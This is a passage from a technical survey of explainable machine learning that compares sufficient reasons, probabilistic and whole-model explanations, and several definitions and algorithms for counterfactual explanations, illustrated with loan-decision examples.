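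*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) offers a related guarantee without using logic. Its algorithm searches for rules, called anchors, under which the model's decision stays the same with high probability. It treats the model as a black box and estimates this probability by running the model on samples, so the guarantee is statistical.

*What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) instead replaces each removed feature with its average in the data. A sufficient input subset is a small set S for which the output f(x_S), with averages in place of the other features, is at least a threshold τ. To find one, the method repeatedly removes the feature whose removal lowers the output least. It continues until no features remain, even if the output falls below τ earlier, because later removals may raise it again. It then restores features in reverse order until the output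 reaches τ. Next, it sets these features aside and looks for another subset among the rest. In a beer review that a network had rated positive for aroma, it found three separate groups of words, each enough for the rating.

The subsets must not overlap, which keeps their number small but can leave out a reason. If an applicant without warning signs replaces the average, the method might return {1, 2} first for lender A. The remaining features, savings and guarantor, do not lead to a rejection on their own, so the search would stop and miss {1, 3, 4}, which also includes the low income.

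| Explanation | Values of the other features | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient reason | every possible combination | the decision never changes |
| δ-sufficient reason | random inputs that agree with x on S | the decision stays the same with probability at least δ |
| Anchor | random samples | the same, with the probability estimated from the samples |
| Sufficient input subset | averages | the output is at least τ for this one input |

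### When knowing more makes the decision less certain

The strict guarantee has a property that the probabilistic one lacks, as a classifier with two yes-or-no features shows. Let F(x) = 1 if x₁ = 1 or x₂ = 0 ("x₁ or not x₂"). Consider the input (1, 1), for which F = 1, and suppose the four possible inputs are equally likely.

- With nothing known, the probability that F = 1 is 3/4, since only (0, 1) gives 0.
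- With x₂ = 1 known, it is 1/2, since the decision now depends on x₁ alone.
- With x₁ = 1 known, it is 1.

Learning x₂ lowers the probability because x₂ = 1 counts against the decision. While x₂ is unknown, it might be 0, which would make F = 1 whatever x₁ is. Adding a feature to a set can therefore make it less sufficient, which cannot happen under the worst-case rule.

As a result, the deletion algorithm can return a set that is not subset-minimal. Let δ = 3/4 and suppose the algorithm checks x₁ first. Removing x₁ leaves {2}, which has a probability of 1/2, below δ, so the algorithm keeps x₁. It then removes x₂ and returns {1}. But the empty set also reaches 3/4, so x₁ was not needed.

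In this case, going through the features a second time would correct the mistake. Arenas and colleagues give an example in which that does not help. Their classifier has three yes-or-no features and returns 0 if exactly two of them are 1, and 1 otherwise. At (1, 1, 1) with δ = 5/8, the full set qualifies. Removing any one feature lowers the probability to 1/2, so an algorithm that removes features one at a time cannot remove any. Yet the empty set also qualifies, since five of the eight inputs give 1.

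Arenas and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm finds subset-minimal δ-sufficient reasons for decision trees in general. The deletion algorithm solves the strict problem (δ = 1) quickly for the same trees. Arenas and colleagues also identify restricted kinds of trees for which the probabilistic problem is tractable, such as those in which changing a feature from 0 to 1 can never turn a positive decision into a negative one.

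*Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) avoids the difficulty by limiting the joint probability that a random input agrees with x on S and receives a different decision, instead of the conditional probability. Fixing another feature cannot raise this joint probability, so the deletion algorithm works again, and it is efficient for decision trees. However, S can meet the new condition simply because few inputs agree with x on S. If S contains ten independent yes-or-no features with equally likely values, at most one input in 1,024 agrees with x on all of them. The joint probability is then below 0.1 per cent even if the model ignores all ten.

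### Single predictions and whole models

In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) show that many of these problems can be written as finding a small feature set S with v(S) ≥ δ, for some value function v. For a single prediction, v(S) is the probability in the definition of a δ-sufficient reason. For the whole model, it is the average of that probability over all inputs x. Two other value functions cover contrastive reasons, which are sets of features that can alter the decision when changed. Strict guarantees correspond to δ = 1.

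What an algorithm can achieve depends on how v behaves as S grows. Bassan and colleagues examine three properties:

- Monotonicity: adding a feature never lowers v.
- Supermodularity: a feature adds at least as much to a larger set as to a smaller set inside it.
- Submodularity: a feature adds at most as much to a larger set as to a smaller set inside it.

For single predictions, v is not guaranteed to have any of these properties. For whole models, both versions of v are monotone under any distribution. If the features are independent, the sufficient version is also supermodular and the contrastive version is also submodular.

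Averaging over inputs restores monotonicity. Let p be the probability that F = 1, given the known features. Two random inputs that share these features receive the same decision with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is smallest at p = 1/2 and grows as p moves towards 0 or 1. Suppose we learn another binary feature, which is 1 with probability q, and that p becomes p₁ if the feature is 1 and p₀ if it is 0. The expected probability of agreement then rises by 2q(1 − q)(p₁ − p₀)², which cannot be negative.

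In the classifier "x₁ or not x₂", learning x₂ at (1, 1) lowers the probability of the actual decision from 3/4 to 1/2. Averaged over all four inputs, learning x₂ raises this probability from 5/8 to 3/4, because x₂ = 0 determines the decision at two of them. A feature that is informative on average can therefore make the decision for a particular individual harder to predict.

Supermodularity needs independent features. In the example of the lender that looks only at savings, income adds 1/2 to the whole-model value when nothing else is known, because it reveals the savings, but it adds nothing once the savings are known.

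These properties lead to very different results for the two kinds of explanation. In the table, a tree ensemble is a group of decision trees that vote, and "efficient" means the running time grows at most as a fixed power of the input size. The negative results assume P ≠ NP.

| Task | Single prediction | Whole model |
|---|---|---|
| Subset-minimal sufficient set for a decision tree, independent features | no efficient algorithm | efficient |
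| Subset-minimal sufficient or contrastive set for a neural network or tree ensemble, replacement values from a dataset | no efficient algorithm | efficient |
| Smallest set of either kind for a neural network or tree ensemble, replacement values from a dataset with independent features | no efficient algorithm stays within a fixed multiple of the smallest size | efficient to within a factor that depends on the dataset |

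The positive results for subset-minimal sets use the deletion algorithm, which is reliable because of monotonicity. To approximate a smallest set, Bassan and colleagues start from the empty set and repeatedly add the feature that raises v most. For contrastive sets, the resulting set is larger than the smallest one by a factor that grows at most with the logarithm of the number of data points. The bound for sufficient sets has an additional term that depends on how strongly the features interact. Both bounds require independent features, which are rare in real data on applicants or patients.

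The negative results for networks hold even under the simplest removal rule, which sets every removed feature to 0. The proof starts from the hard problem of deciding whether any assignment of 0s and 1s makes a given logical formula true. If the assignment of all 1s does, the answer is yes. Otherwise, one can build a network that returns 1 if the formula is true or all inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise, then ask for an explanation of its output for the input of all 1s. Setting some features to 0 preserves this output only if the resulting assignment makes the formula true. The full feature set is therefore subset-minimal exactly when no assignment makes the formula true, so an efficient algorithm for finding subset-minimal sets would also solve the original problem efficiently.

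The default-value rule and the strict guarantee are hard to apply to networks for opposite reasons. With a default value, each check takes a single run of the network, but n checks are not enough because v can fall and rise again as features are removed. With the strict guarantee, n checks are enough, but each one has to cover every possible replacement. Explaining a whole model instead of a single prediction avoids both problems, but a loan applicant can't learn what determined their own decision from a set of features that usually determines the lender's decisions.

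### Size and cost in practice

Hardness proofs concern the most difficult cases, and typical ones can be much easier. Marques-Silva points out that programs for solving logical formulas routinely handle millions of variables and have found explanations for random forests, a common kind of tree ensemble, faster than heuristic methods. Arenas and colleagues also used such programs to find δ-sufficient reasons for decision trees, despite their own hardness result.

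These feature sets have been hardest to compute for neural networks. Earlier logic-based methods could explain networks with about 20 ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. In 2023, Huang and Marques-Silva explained 45 networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with 300 ReLU units but only five input features. They allowed up to 4,800 seconds for each check of whether a feature could be dropped. If a check runs out of time, the algorithm keeps the feature, so the set still guarantees the decision within the chosen distance of the original input but may be larger than necessary. Increasing that distance from 0.05 to 0.1 slowed the computation because there were more possible inputs to rule out.

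The more persistent objection is that strict explanations often contain too many features for people to use. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) argue this, citing psychological studies reporting that people can hold about seven items in short-term memory but reason about only four or five interacting ones. In their example, a strict explanation of a loan approval lists six conditions, including citizenship, income, debt and length of employment, but 98 per cent of applicants who match on income and debt alone might be approved. Strict explanations of whole models can be larger still because, according to Bassan and colleagues, they must contain every feature that ever affects a decision, which may be nearly all of them.

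The objection is convincing when the other conditions matter only in rare or impossible combinations. But the shorter explanation's 98 per cent depends on the distribution used to calculate it. If the figure comes from uniformly random combinations of features, it is weak evidence about the people who actually apply. An auditor who wants to establish that no combination of the other features can reverse a decision still needs the strict version.

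Koriche and colleagues propose an explanation that combines a small feature set with scores. It is a linear formula that reproduces the model's output at x and gives a nonzero weight to at most k features. In one of their examples, a borrower pays 8 per cent interest, with a low debt ratio contributing −3 points and a short credit history +11. A feature set could name these two features but not show that one lowers the rate and the other raises it. The formula's contributions add up to the prediction, whereas Shapley values add up to v(N) − v(∅).

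Their ideal formula minimises the probability or size of an error among inputs to which it assigns the same value as it does to x. Under standard assumptions, finding this formula for a neural network is harder than solving an NP-complete problem. They therefore minimise the formula's average squared error on random inputs near x. They prove that the error they want to minimise is at most (1 + e^−σ)^k times this average, where σ measures how closely the random inputs cluster around x. With two features, the factor is 4 for uniformly random inputs and about 1.3 for σ = 2. In their experiments, an exact solver found provably best formulas for the sampled inputs within seconds on small and medium datasets, but on the largest it could not prove that its formulas were best. A faster approximate method worked at every size, and its errors rarely differed from the solver's by more than a few hundredths.

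## Counterfactual explanations and their definitions

A counterfactual explanation shows which new values would have led to a different decision, whereas a sufficient reason only explains why an applicant received the one they did. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a person whose lender refused a loan at an annual income of £30,000 and would have offered it at £45,000. They propose such statements to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time, none of which requires knowing how the model works internally.

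### Searching for a nearby input

Suppose the model's output should reach a target y′. Wachter and colleagues look for the altered input x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises outputs that miss the target, and d measures the distance between x and x′. The software minimises the sum for one value of λ, then raises λ and repeats until f(x′) is close enough to y′. This is much like training a network, except that the weights stay fixed and the input changes. The search can get stuck at an input that is better than its immediate neighbours but not the best overall, so the software runs it from several random starting points and keeps the best result.

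Many inputs reach the target, and the choice of d determines which one the method returns. Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| / MADᵢ

where MADᵢ is the median absolute deviation of feature i, meaning the median distance of its values from their own median. Dividing by it makes a change in income comparable with a change in age, and a feature that varies widely in the data can change more at the same cost.

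Adding up absolute changes also favours sparse counterfactuals, which change only a few features. Suppose a score of 3a + b has to rise by 10, and a and b are on comparable scales. The smallest total change raises a alone, by 10/3. If d is the sum of squared changes instead, the smallest d comes from raising a by 3 and b by 1, because with squaring, one large change adds more to d than several smaller ones with the same total.

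Wachter and colleagues demonstrate the effect of the distance on a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. For one student with an above-average prediction, they searched for the nearest input with an average one:

| Distance | Earlier grade average | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| (original values) | 3.1 | 39.0 |
| squared changes | 1.5 | 38.4 |
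| squared changes, scaled by each feature's spread | 3.0 | 34.0 |
| absolute changes, divided by MAD | 3.1 | 34.0 |

Without scaling, the search tended to change the grade average, because grade averages are smaller numbers than exam scores. For another student, it returned a grade average of −1.6, which is impossible.

For the two Black students among the five in this test, the counterfactual also changed their race to white, which shows that the network's predictions for them depended on race. The counterfactuals for the white students left race unchanged, although the same network made their predictions. A feature that a counterfactual leaves unchanged may therefore still influence the model.

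### Plausible, actionable and diverse counterfactuals

An input can be very close to x and still explain nothing. Image classifiers often change their label after alterations that people can barely see, called adversarial perturbations. One standard definition of such a perturbation, the smallest change to an image that alters its classification, also defines a counterfactual. Wachter and colleagues suggest that these altered images lie slightly outside the space of real images. A counterfactual should therefore also be plausible, meaning it resembles inputs that occur in practice. For tabular data, a simple precaution is to keep every value within the range seen in training, as Wachter and colleagues did in a test on diabetes risk.

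Actionability requires that the person can make the change. A loan applicant cannot become younger, and can raise their income only within limits. Features also depend on each other, so a higher income might require a different job. The search by Wachter and colleagues ignores such dependencies because, they argue, an accurate causal model is hard to build and to explain to the public. Ignoring dependencies is reasonable if the aim is to check the data for errors, but less so if the applicant wants advice.

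Because nobody knows in advance which change will suit a given person, it can help to offer several. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced DiCE, a method that finds k counterfactuals c₁, …, c_k together by minimising

(1/k) Σ loss(f(cᵢ)) + (λ₁/k) Σ d(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ det(K)

The first two terms play the same roles as before, averaged over the k inputs. The last term rewards diversity through det(K), the determinant of the k-by-k matrix K with entries 1/(1 + d(cᵢ, cⱼ)). For two counterfactuals a distance d apart, the determinant is 1 − 1/(1 + d)², which is 0 if they are identical, 3/4 if d = 1, and close to 1 if they are far apart.

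DiCE also uses a different loss, which falls to zero once the output has passed the decision threshold by a margin, at an estimated probability of about 0.73. A squared loss with a target of 1 keeps pushing the output upwards after the decision has changed, which makes the counterfactual more extreme than necessary.

The formula has no term for sparsity, so after the search DiCE resets slightly changed numerical features to their original values, one at a time, as long as the new decision holds. Users can limit each feature's range or keep some features fixed. Mothilal and colleagues also propose a filter that discards causally impossible results, such as a higher degree at a younger age.

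DiCE was tested on four datasets about income, loans, credit risk and bail, with 500 inputs per dataset. Nearly all the counterfactuals it returned were valid and distinct, even when ten were requested at once. Methods without a diversity term produced more duplicates and failures as the number requested grew. On the loan data, DiCE's counterfactuals differed from each other in their numerical features by up to eleven times as much as the other methods' did. However, DiCE's counterfactuals were also further from the original input, since a more varied set cannot stay as close to one point.

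An example from Mothilal and colleagues shows how a valid counterfactual can be poor advice. The model predicted that a single 22-year-old woman with a service job would earn no more than $50,000. According to one counterfactual, the prediction would change if she finished professional school, worked 57 hours a week and got married. Mothilal and colleagues attribute the marriage condition to a correlation in the data between being married and earning more. The counterfactual is true of the model, but it isn't evidence that marriage would raise her income.

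### Deleting words until the class changes

Documents allow a simpler search, because each word is either present or absent. Martens and Provost, in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, developed such a search in 2014 for companies that keep advertisements off objectionable web pages. Their classifiers use tens of thousands to millions of words, so a list of weights would be too long to read. Their explanation is a minimal set of words whose deletion changes the page's class. For one page that a model had classified as adult content, the set had six words, including "welcome" and "enter". Adult sites often open with a page that welcomes visitors and has them confirm their age, which is why these seemingly harmless words appear in the set.

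If the classifier is linear, a smallest set is easy to find. *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes how the method ranks the words by their weight times their value in the document, then deletes them starting with the highest. Suppose four words contribute 5, 4, 2 and 1 to a score of 12, and the page counts as objectionable if its score exceeds 4. Deleting the first word leaves 7 and deleting the second leaves 3, so the explanation contains two words. This is a smallest set because no single word is enough, and no other pair lowers the score by more.

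In nonlinear models, a word's effect can depend on the other words, so this ranking is not available. *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data* (2019) found that the word-deletion search was usually faster than two alternatives based on LIME and SHAP, but in a non-negligible number of cases it reached its stopping limit without finding an explanation. *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual* (2020) applies the same definition to images, with segments in place of words.

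Wachter and colleagues object that the method does not extend easily to numerical features, or even to adding words. Deletion is convenient, though, because a deleted word has only one new state, so a list of the deleted words fully describes the altered document. A feature such as income can take many new values, so naming the feature does not specify what it should change to. Whether such a change counts as removing the feature is a separate question.

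### Four meanings of "counterfactual"

Authors use the word for at least four different things. In the example of the refused loan, they are:

- the altered input x′, a complete application with an income of £45,000 and everything else as before
- its change set, the features on which x′ and x differ, here {income}
- a contrastive reason, a set S for which some new values flip the decision while all other features stay fixed
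- a rule that guarantees the flip, such as "every applicant with an income of at least £45,000 and no debts gets the loan"

In symbols, S is a contrastive reason if F(x_N∖S, z_S) ≠ F(x) for some z. This condition has to hold for only one z, whereas the condition for a sufficient reason must hold for every z.

The change set of any counterfactual is a contrastive reason, because x′ supplies the values that flip the decision. But a contrastive reason can contain features that do not need to change. If {income} is a contrastive reason, so is {income, age}. In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) therefore reserve the term "contrastive explanation" for subset-minimal contrastive reasons. In their example, a decision tree predicts that a user will read a short text by a known author, and {length} is a contrastive explanation because the tree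 would predict that the user skips a long one.

The nearest counterfactual does not always have a subset-minimal change set. In the example with the score 3a + b, the nearest input by squared distance changes both features, although changing a alone would be enough. This cannot happen if the distance is the number of changed features, because a smaller change set would give a nearer input.

Lender A's signs are either present or absent, so each change set determines one altered application. As the "remove" problem showed, lender A approves the loan if sign 1 (low income) changes, or if sign 2 (the past default) changes together with sign 3 (little savings) or sign 4 (no guarantor). The subset-minimal change sets are therefore

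{1}, {2, 3} and {2, 4}

Of the 16 possible sets, 11 flip the decision, and each of these contains at least one of the three.

If d counts the changed signs, the nearest counterfactual is the application with a higher income. If d instead gives a change in income a weight of 3 and every other change a weight of 1, {2, 3} and {2, 4} tie for the nearest, at a distance of 2. Neither helps the applicant, because both require undoing a past default, which is impossible. A method that changes only what the applicant can influence would return {1} under both distances.

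For lender A, each of the three change sets also gives a rule that guarantees approval. For example, an applicant with no past default and good savings gets the loan at any income, with or without a guarantor. This is because the original applicant has every warning sign, so any further change can only help. In other models, a changed decision may depend on the features that stayed the same.

### Nine axioms and five types of counterfactual

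Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, give a systematic way to compare such definitions. They treat an explanation as a set of feature values, such as "temperature = hot", and an explainer as a function that returns a collection of these sets for each classifier and input x. They define nine properties, or axioms, that an explainer might have.

| Axiom | Requirement |
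|---|---|
| Success | there is at least one explanation for every input |
| Non-triviality | no explanation is empty |
| Equivalence | inputs with the same decision have the same explanations |
| Feasibility | an explanation contains only values that x has |
| Coreness | an explanation contains only values shared by all inputs with the same decision as x |
| Sceptical validity | changing all the explanation's values in x, and nothing else, flips the decision whatever the new values are |
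| Novelty | an explanation contains no value that x has |
| Strong validity | every input with the explanation's values receives a different decision from x |
| Weak validity | putting the explanation's values into x flips the decision |

Some axioms follow from others. For instance, strong validity implies weak validity because x with the new values inserted is one of the inputs that strong validity covers.

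No explainer can have all nine properties. Amgoud and Cooper prove that seven combinations are impossible, and success is part of each. (An explainer that never returns anything would satisfy the other eight axioms trivially.) Some of the conflicts are easy to see:

- Success, feasibility and weak validity: putting values into x that it already has changes nothing.
- Success, non-triviality, feasibility and novelty: a non-empty set cannot contain only values of x and also none of them.
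- Success, non-triviality and coreness: the inputs with a given decision may have no value in common.
- Success, non-triviality and equivalence, together with either feasibility or novelty: two inputs with the same decision may share no value, and between them they may cover every value there is.

The other two conflicts concern guarantees. In one example, feature a can be 0 or 1, feature b can be 0, 1 or 2, and a classifier returns 1 only if a = 0 and b = 1. At the input (0, 0), changing b to 1 flips the decision, but changing b to 2 does not, and no change that includes a does. No set of features therefore guarantees a flip for all new values, so success, feasibility and sceptical validity are incompatible. At (1, 1), only a = 0 and b = 1 together guarantee the output 1. Since b is already 1, this explanation violates novelty, so success, novelty and strong validity are also incompatible.

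The axioms lead to five types of counterfactual. Amgoud and Cooper illustrate them with a classifier that chooses an outing from the temperature and a friend's favourite activity. It chooses the beach on hot days. It chooses the mountains on mild days if the friend likes climbing, and on freezing days if the friend likes skiing. Otherwise it chooses the cinema. The last column below lists the one-value explanations for its choice of the mountains when the day is mild and the friend likes climbing.

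| Type | Meaning | Defining axioms | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global necessary reason | all inputs with this decision have these values | non-triviality, coreness | none |
| Sceptical necessary reason | replacing these values of x with any others flips the decision | feasibility, sceptical validity | mild; climbing |
| Global sufficient reason | all inputs with these values receive a different decision | strong validity | hot; reading |
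| Sceptical sufficient reason | the same, using only values that x does not have | novelty, strong validity | hot; reading |
| Credulous sufficient reason | putting these new values into x flips the decision | novelty, weak validity | hot; freezing; reading; skiing |

"Sufficient" here means sufficient for a different decision, whereas the sufficient reasons of formal explainability preserve the original one. An explainer satisfies the axioms in a table row if and only if it returns only explanations of that row's type.

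The credulous type is the weakest. On a freezing day with a friend who likes reading, the classifier chooses the cinema. Skiing is a credulous sufficient reason against this choice, because the classifier would choose the mountains if the friend liked skiing. But skiing alone does not guarantee a different choice, since the classifier would still choose the cinema for that friend on a mild day. The change also depends on the freezing temperature, which stays the same. "Freezing and skiing" does guarantee a different choice, so it is a global sufficient reason, but it is not a sceptical one because the day was already freezing.

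Amgoud and Cooper found that nearly all existing explainers return credulous sufficient reasons, including those of Wachter and colleagues and Mothilal and colleagues, and those that minimise the number of changed features. The main exceptions are two earlier explainers that return global necessary reasons. Amgoud and Cooper also proved that any explainer with success, novelty and weak validity is equivalent to one that ranks all sets of new values that flip the decision above everything else and returns the top-ranked sets. These explainers can therefore differ only in how they rank the sets that flip the decision, for example by distance or by number of features.

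A statement such as "you would have received the loan with an income of £45,000" describes the same application with only the income changed. An applicant who later reaches that income may still be refused if they have also changed jobs or taken on debt.

Amgoud and Cooper prefer necessary reasons where they exist, because people tend to like short explanations. They base this preference on earlier research in cognitive science and did not test the five types on users. For the beach on a hot day, there is one global necessary reason ("hot") but eight global sufficient reasons. Necessary reasons work better for features with few values than for numerical ones. An applicant who earns £30,001 instead of £30,000 will probably still be rejected, so {income} is not a sceptical necessary reason even if a much higher income would secure the loan.

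They also criticise contrastive reasons that name features without giving new values. The new values are obvious for yes-or-no features, but otherwise the user learns only that some change to those features would work. This is a serious weakness in advice to an applicant, but it matters less in a comparison with attribution scores, which also name features without giving new values.

Verifying that a counterfactual works is much easier than verifying that it is the nearest one. For yes-or-no features and a classifier written as a logical formula, the first check takes a single evaluation of the classifier. Amgoud and Cooper prove that the second is co-NP-complete, so no efficient algorithm can do it in general unless P = NP. A search that adjusts x′ in small steps can therefore find a counterfactual that changes the prediction without guaranteeing that no closer one exists.

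### All the nearest flips

In philosophy, a counterfactual is a conditional statement rather than an altered input. In Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis's account, "if A were the case, B would be the case" is true if B holds in all the closest possible worlds where A holds. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) applies this idea to classifiers. The possible worlds are inputs, and the distance between two inputs is the number of features on which they differ. Among the inputs that receive a different decision from x, a closest-world explanation lists all those closest to x, joined by "or".

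Their example is a classifier with three yes-or-no features that returns 1 if

(x₁ and x₂) or x₃

At the input (1, 0, 0), it returns 0. Three inputs differ from this one in a single feature:

- (0, 0, 0), which gives 0
- (1, 1, 0), which gives 1
- (1, 0, 1), which gives 1

The closest-world explanation is therefore "x₂ = 1 or x₃ = 1". A method that returns a single nearest input would report only one of these, and which one may depend on its search order.

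Listing every nearest flip can be impractical because their number can grow exponentially with the number of features, and can be infinite when features are continuous. Ignatiev and colleagues therefore propose a second kind of explanation that covers fewer options but gives a stronger guarantee about each.

### Guaranteeing the flip beyond one input

A conjunctive counterfactual has three parts: a set C of features to change, an altered input x′ that supplies their new values, and a set D of features that must keep their original values. Ignatiev and colleagues call x′ the witness and D the support. Together they satisfy

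F(x′_C, x_D, z_rest) ≠ F(x) for every z

where "rest" stands for all features outside C and D. These remaining features are free to take any value.

The classifier above has two such explanations at (1, 0, 0). The first has C = {2}, the witness (1, 1, 0) and the support D = {1}, because the output is 1 whenever x₁ and x₂ are both 1, whatever x₃ is. The second has C = {3}, the witness (1, 0, 1) and an empty support, because x₃ = 1 makes the output 1 regardless of x₁ and x₂. Without the supports, the change sets {2} and {3} would look equally good, even though the first change would fail if x₁ also changed.

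Every contrastive reason can be the set C of such an explanation, provided that D is large enough. If D contains all the other features, the condition covers only x′ itself and adds nothing to an ordinary counterfactual. The value of the explanation therefore lies in finding a small support. The algorithm does this in two stages, each of which resembles the deletion algorithm for sufficient reasons:

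1. Start with C = N and any input that has a different decision. Go through the features, and drop each one from C if the decision can still flip without changing it. The last flipped input found is the witness x′.
2. Start with all features fixed at their values in x′. Go through the features outside C, and free each one if the new decision still holds for all its values. Those that remain fixed form the support D.

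The second stage does not need to test the features in C. If one of them could vary freely without affecting the new decision, it could return to its original value, so C would not be minimal. With n features, the algorithm needs n checks in the first stage and n − |C| in the second, although each check can be slow for a large model. Neither stage uses a distance, so C is subset-minimal but not necessarily as small as possible. For lender A, the algorithm could return {2, 3} instead of {1}.

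### Tests on tree ensembles and networks

Ignatiev and colleagues tested both kinds of explanation on 3,755 predictions from 21 datasets with 7 to 60 features. On each dataset, they trained a tree ensemble and a small ReLU network with hidden layers of 16 and 8 units. For the tree ensembles, computing a conjunctive counterfactual took 2.1 seconds on average and always finished. Listing all the nearest flips exceeded the five-minute limit in 428 cases. In the cases that finished, the number of nearest flips ranged from 1 to 17,697. The median was 19, which is probably still too many for an applicant to use.

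They also compared conjunctive counterfactuals with three methods that return a single altered input. One, Growing Spheres, samples inputs in widening rings around x. The table gives averages, and those for the number of changed features include only cases where the method found a real flip.

| Method | Features changed, tree ensembles | Time | Features changed, networks | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
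| Conjunctive counterfactual | 1.97 | 2.1 s | 2.06 | 0.3 s |
| DiCE | 2.31 | 0.5 s | 2.08 | 0.4 s |
| Growing Spheres | 3.51 | 5.5 s | 9.84 | 27.6 s |
| Wachter and colleagues | 20.59 | 41.1 s | 20.12 | 4.2 s |

The conjunctive counterfactual changed no more features than DiCE in 87 per cent of cases for tree ensembles and 80 per cent for networks, so the guarantee usually did not require changing more features. However, DiCE was about four times as fast on the tree ensembles.

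The last row needs more caution. Wachter and colleagues reported counterfactuals that changed only one or two of the eight features in their diabetes examples. The software in this comparison set a target probability of 1, far higher than needed to flip the decision, and started from an existing input with the desired decision. That input may differ from x in almost every feature, and a numerical search may not return each feature exactly to its original value. Ignatiev and colleagues themselves advise against reading the results as a general ranking, because the methods minimise different things.

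How useful the guarantee is depends on the model. For tree ensembles, an average of 58 per cent of the features were free, and in only 0.2 per cent of cases was no feature free, so that the guarantee covered only the witness. For networks, the figures were 17 per cent and 22 per cent. Choosing a witness further from the decision boundary raised the networks' share of free features to 22 per cent and cut the share of cases with no free feature to 12 per cent, because the new decision then tolerates more variation.

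Ignatiev and colleagues also tried to add a guarantee to the other methods' results by computing a sufficient reason for the new decision at each altered input. For DiCE, this reason left out at least one of the changed features in 23 per cent of cases for tree ensembles and 9 per cent for networks. Each omitted feature could have kept its original value without changing the new decision, so at least these shares of DiCE's counterfactuals included a change the applicant did not need to make.

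## Whether changing a feature counts as removing it

DiCE may raise an applicant's income, while the word-deletion search takes words out of a page. Both results are counterfactuals, but only the second looks like the removal of a feature. If changing a feature amounts to removing it, counterfactuals and attribution scores summarise the same experiments and we can compare them directly. The case for this view has four steps:

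1. Every counterfactual x′ has a change set C.
2. Testing x′ means running the model on a hybrid input that keeps the values of x outside C and takes other values inside C.
3. Methods that remove features run the model on the same hybrids.
4. Both kinds of explanation therefore depend on which replacement values the method allows.

### Inputs of the same form

The first two steps follow from the definitions. In the notation for removal, x′ is the hybrid (x_N∖C, x′_C), and C contains at least one feature because x′ receives a different decision. But any input that receives a different decision from x can be written this way, even a stranger's application that differs from x on every feature. The notation is informative only when C is small, and the size of C depends on what counts as a feature. For example, repainting a bird's head in a photograph changes thousands of pixels but perhaps only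 one segment.

The third step holds for the default, marginal and conditional rules, which all evaluate or average f on hybrid inputs (x_S, z_N∖S) that take the features in S from x and the rest from z. Setting S = N∖C and z = x′ gives the counterfactual. The step fails for retrained models and surrogates because they process incomplete inputs in place of f, so f never runs on a hybrid. It also fails for a mask that half blurs a pixel, since the pixel's value then comes from neither x nor z.

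Even where the third step holds, the inputs have the same form but may not be the same. Under the marginal rule, the model receives an applicant with an income of £35,000 and no debts only if someone in the data has that combination.

### One value, an average, or any value that works

The fourth step is true, but it hides a difference in how the methods use replacement values. An invented lender looks only at income and approves anyone who earns at least £30,000. The applicant earns £20,000. In the data, incomes of £10,000, £20,000, £25,000 and £35,000 are equally common, so the mean is £22,500. In the table, v is the value after removing income, where a rejection counts as 1 and an approval as 0.

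| Explanation | What replaces the £20,000 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score or optimised set, default value | one fixed value, here the mean | £22,500 still leads to a rejection, so v = 1 |
| Score or optimised set, marginal rule | an average over the data | three of the four incomes lead to a rejection, so v = 3/4 |
| Sufficient reason | all possible values | some incomes lead to an approval, so every sufficient reason includes income |
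| Contrastive reason | any value that works | £35,000 leads to an approval, so {income} is a contrastive reason |
| Counterfactual | one nearby value, chosen because it works | £35,000, if the search allows only incomes found in the data |

Only a higher income could get this applicant the loan, but income's leave-one-out score is 0 with the mean as the default and 1/4 under the marginal rule.

In every row the model receives definite incomes, so a single run doesn't show whether the method has removed the feature or changed it. The difference is in how the method selects the value. A removal rule fixes the replacement values, or their distribution, before anyone looks at the outcome, whereas a counterfactual search tries values until one flips the decision, then reports it. Raising the income from £20,000 to £35,000 flips the decision, which proves that the lender uses income but doesn't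 show what the lender would do without knowing it. On the marginal rule's estimate, the lender would still reject the applicant three times out of four.

The distinction matters in practice when a value really is unknown. *Evaluating Counterfactual Explanation Methods on Incomplete Inputs* (2026) considers cases such as a power plant with corrupted sensor readings. Most counterfactual methods need a complete input, so the software first fills the gap with an estimate. If the estimate is inaccurate, the recommended change can fail. Suppose our applicant left the income field blank and the software assumed the mean of £22,500. It would advise a rise of £7,500, which would bring the actual income to only £27,500. The paper argues for counterfactual methods that account for the uncertainty instead of relying on a filled-in value.

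### Subtractive counterfactuals

Covert and colleagues connect removal with only one kind of counterfactual reasoning, the subtractive kind. *A Review of Functions of Speculative Thinking* (Huang, Xie and Chen, 2021) describes three kinds that psychologists distinguish. A subtractive counterfactual takes away something that happened, as in "without that drink, we would have caught the train." An additive one adds something that did not happen, such as going to the review session before a failed exam. A substitutive one replaces one thing with another, such as studying instead of playing video games.

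Covert and colleagues call removing a feature subtractive. They describe the counterfactuals of Wachter and colleagues as a different form of reasoning, so the 26 methods they cover include none of this kind. Removal subtracts the information that a feature had a certain value. It cannot take away an applicant's income itself, because every applicant has some income, even if it is zero. In most cases the software has to substitute another number, so the operation is subtractive only in its purpose.

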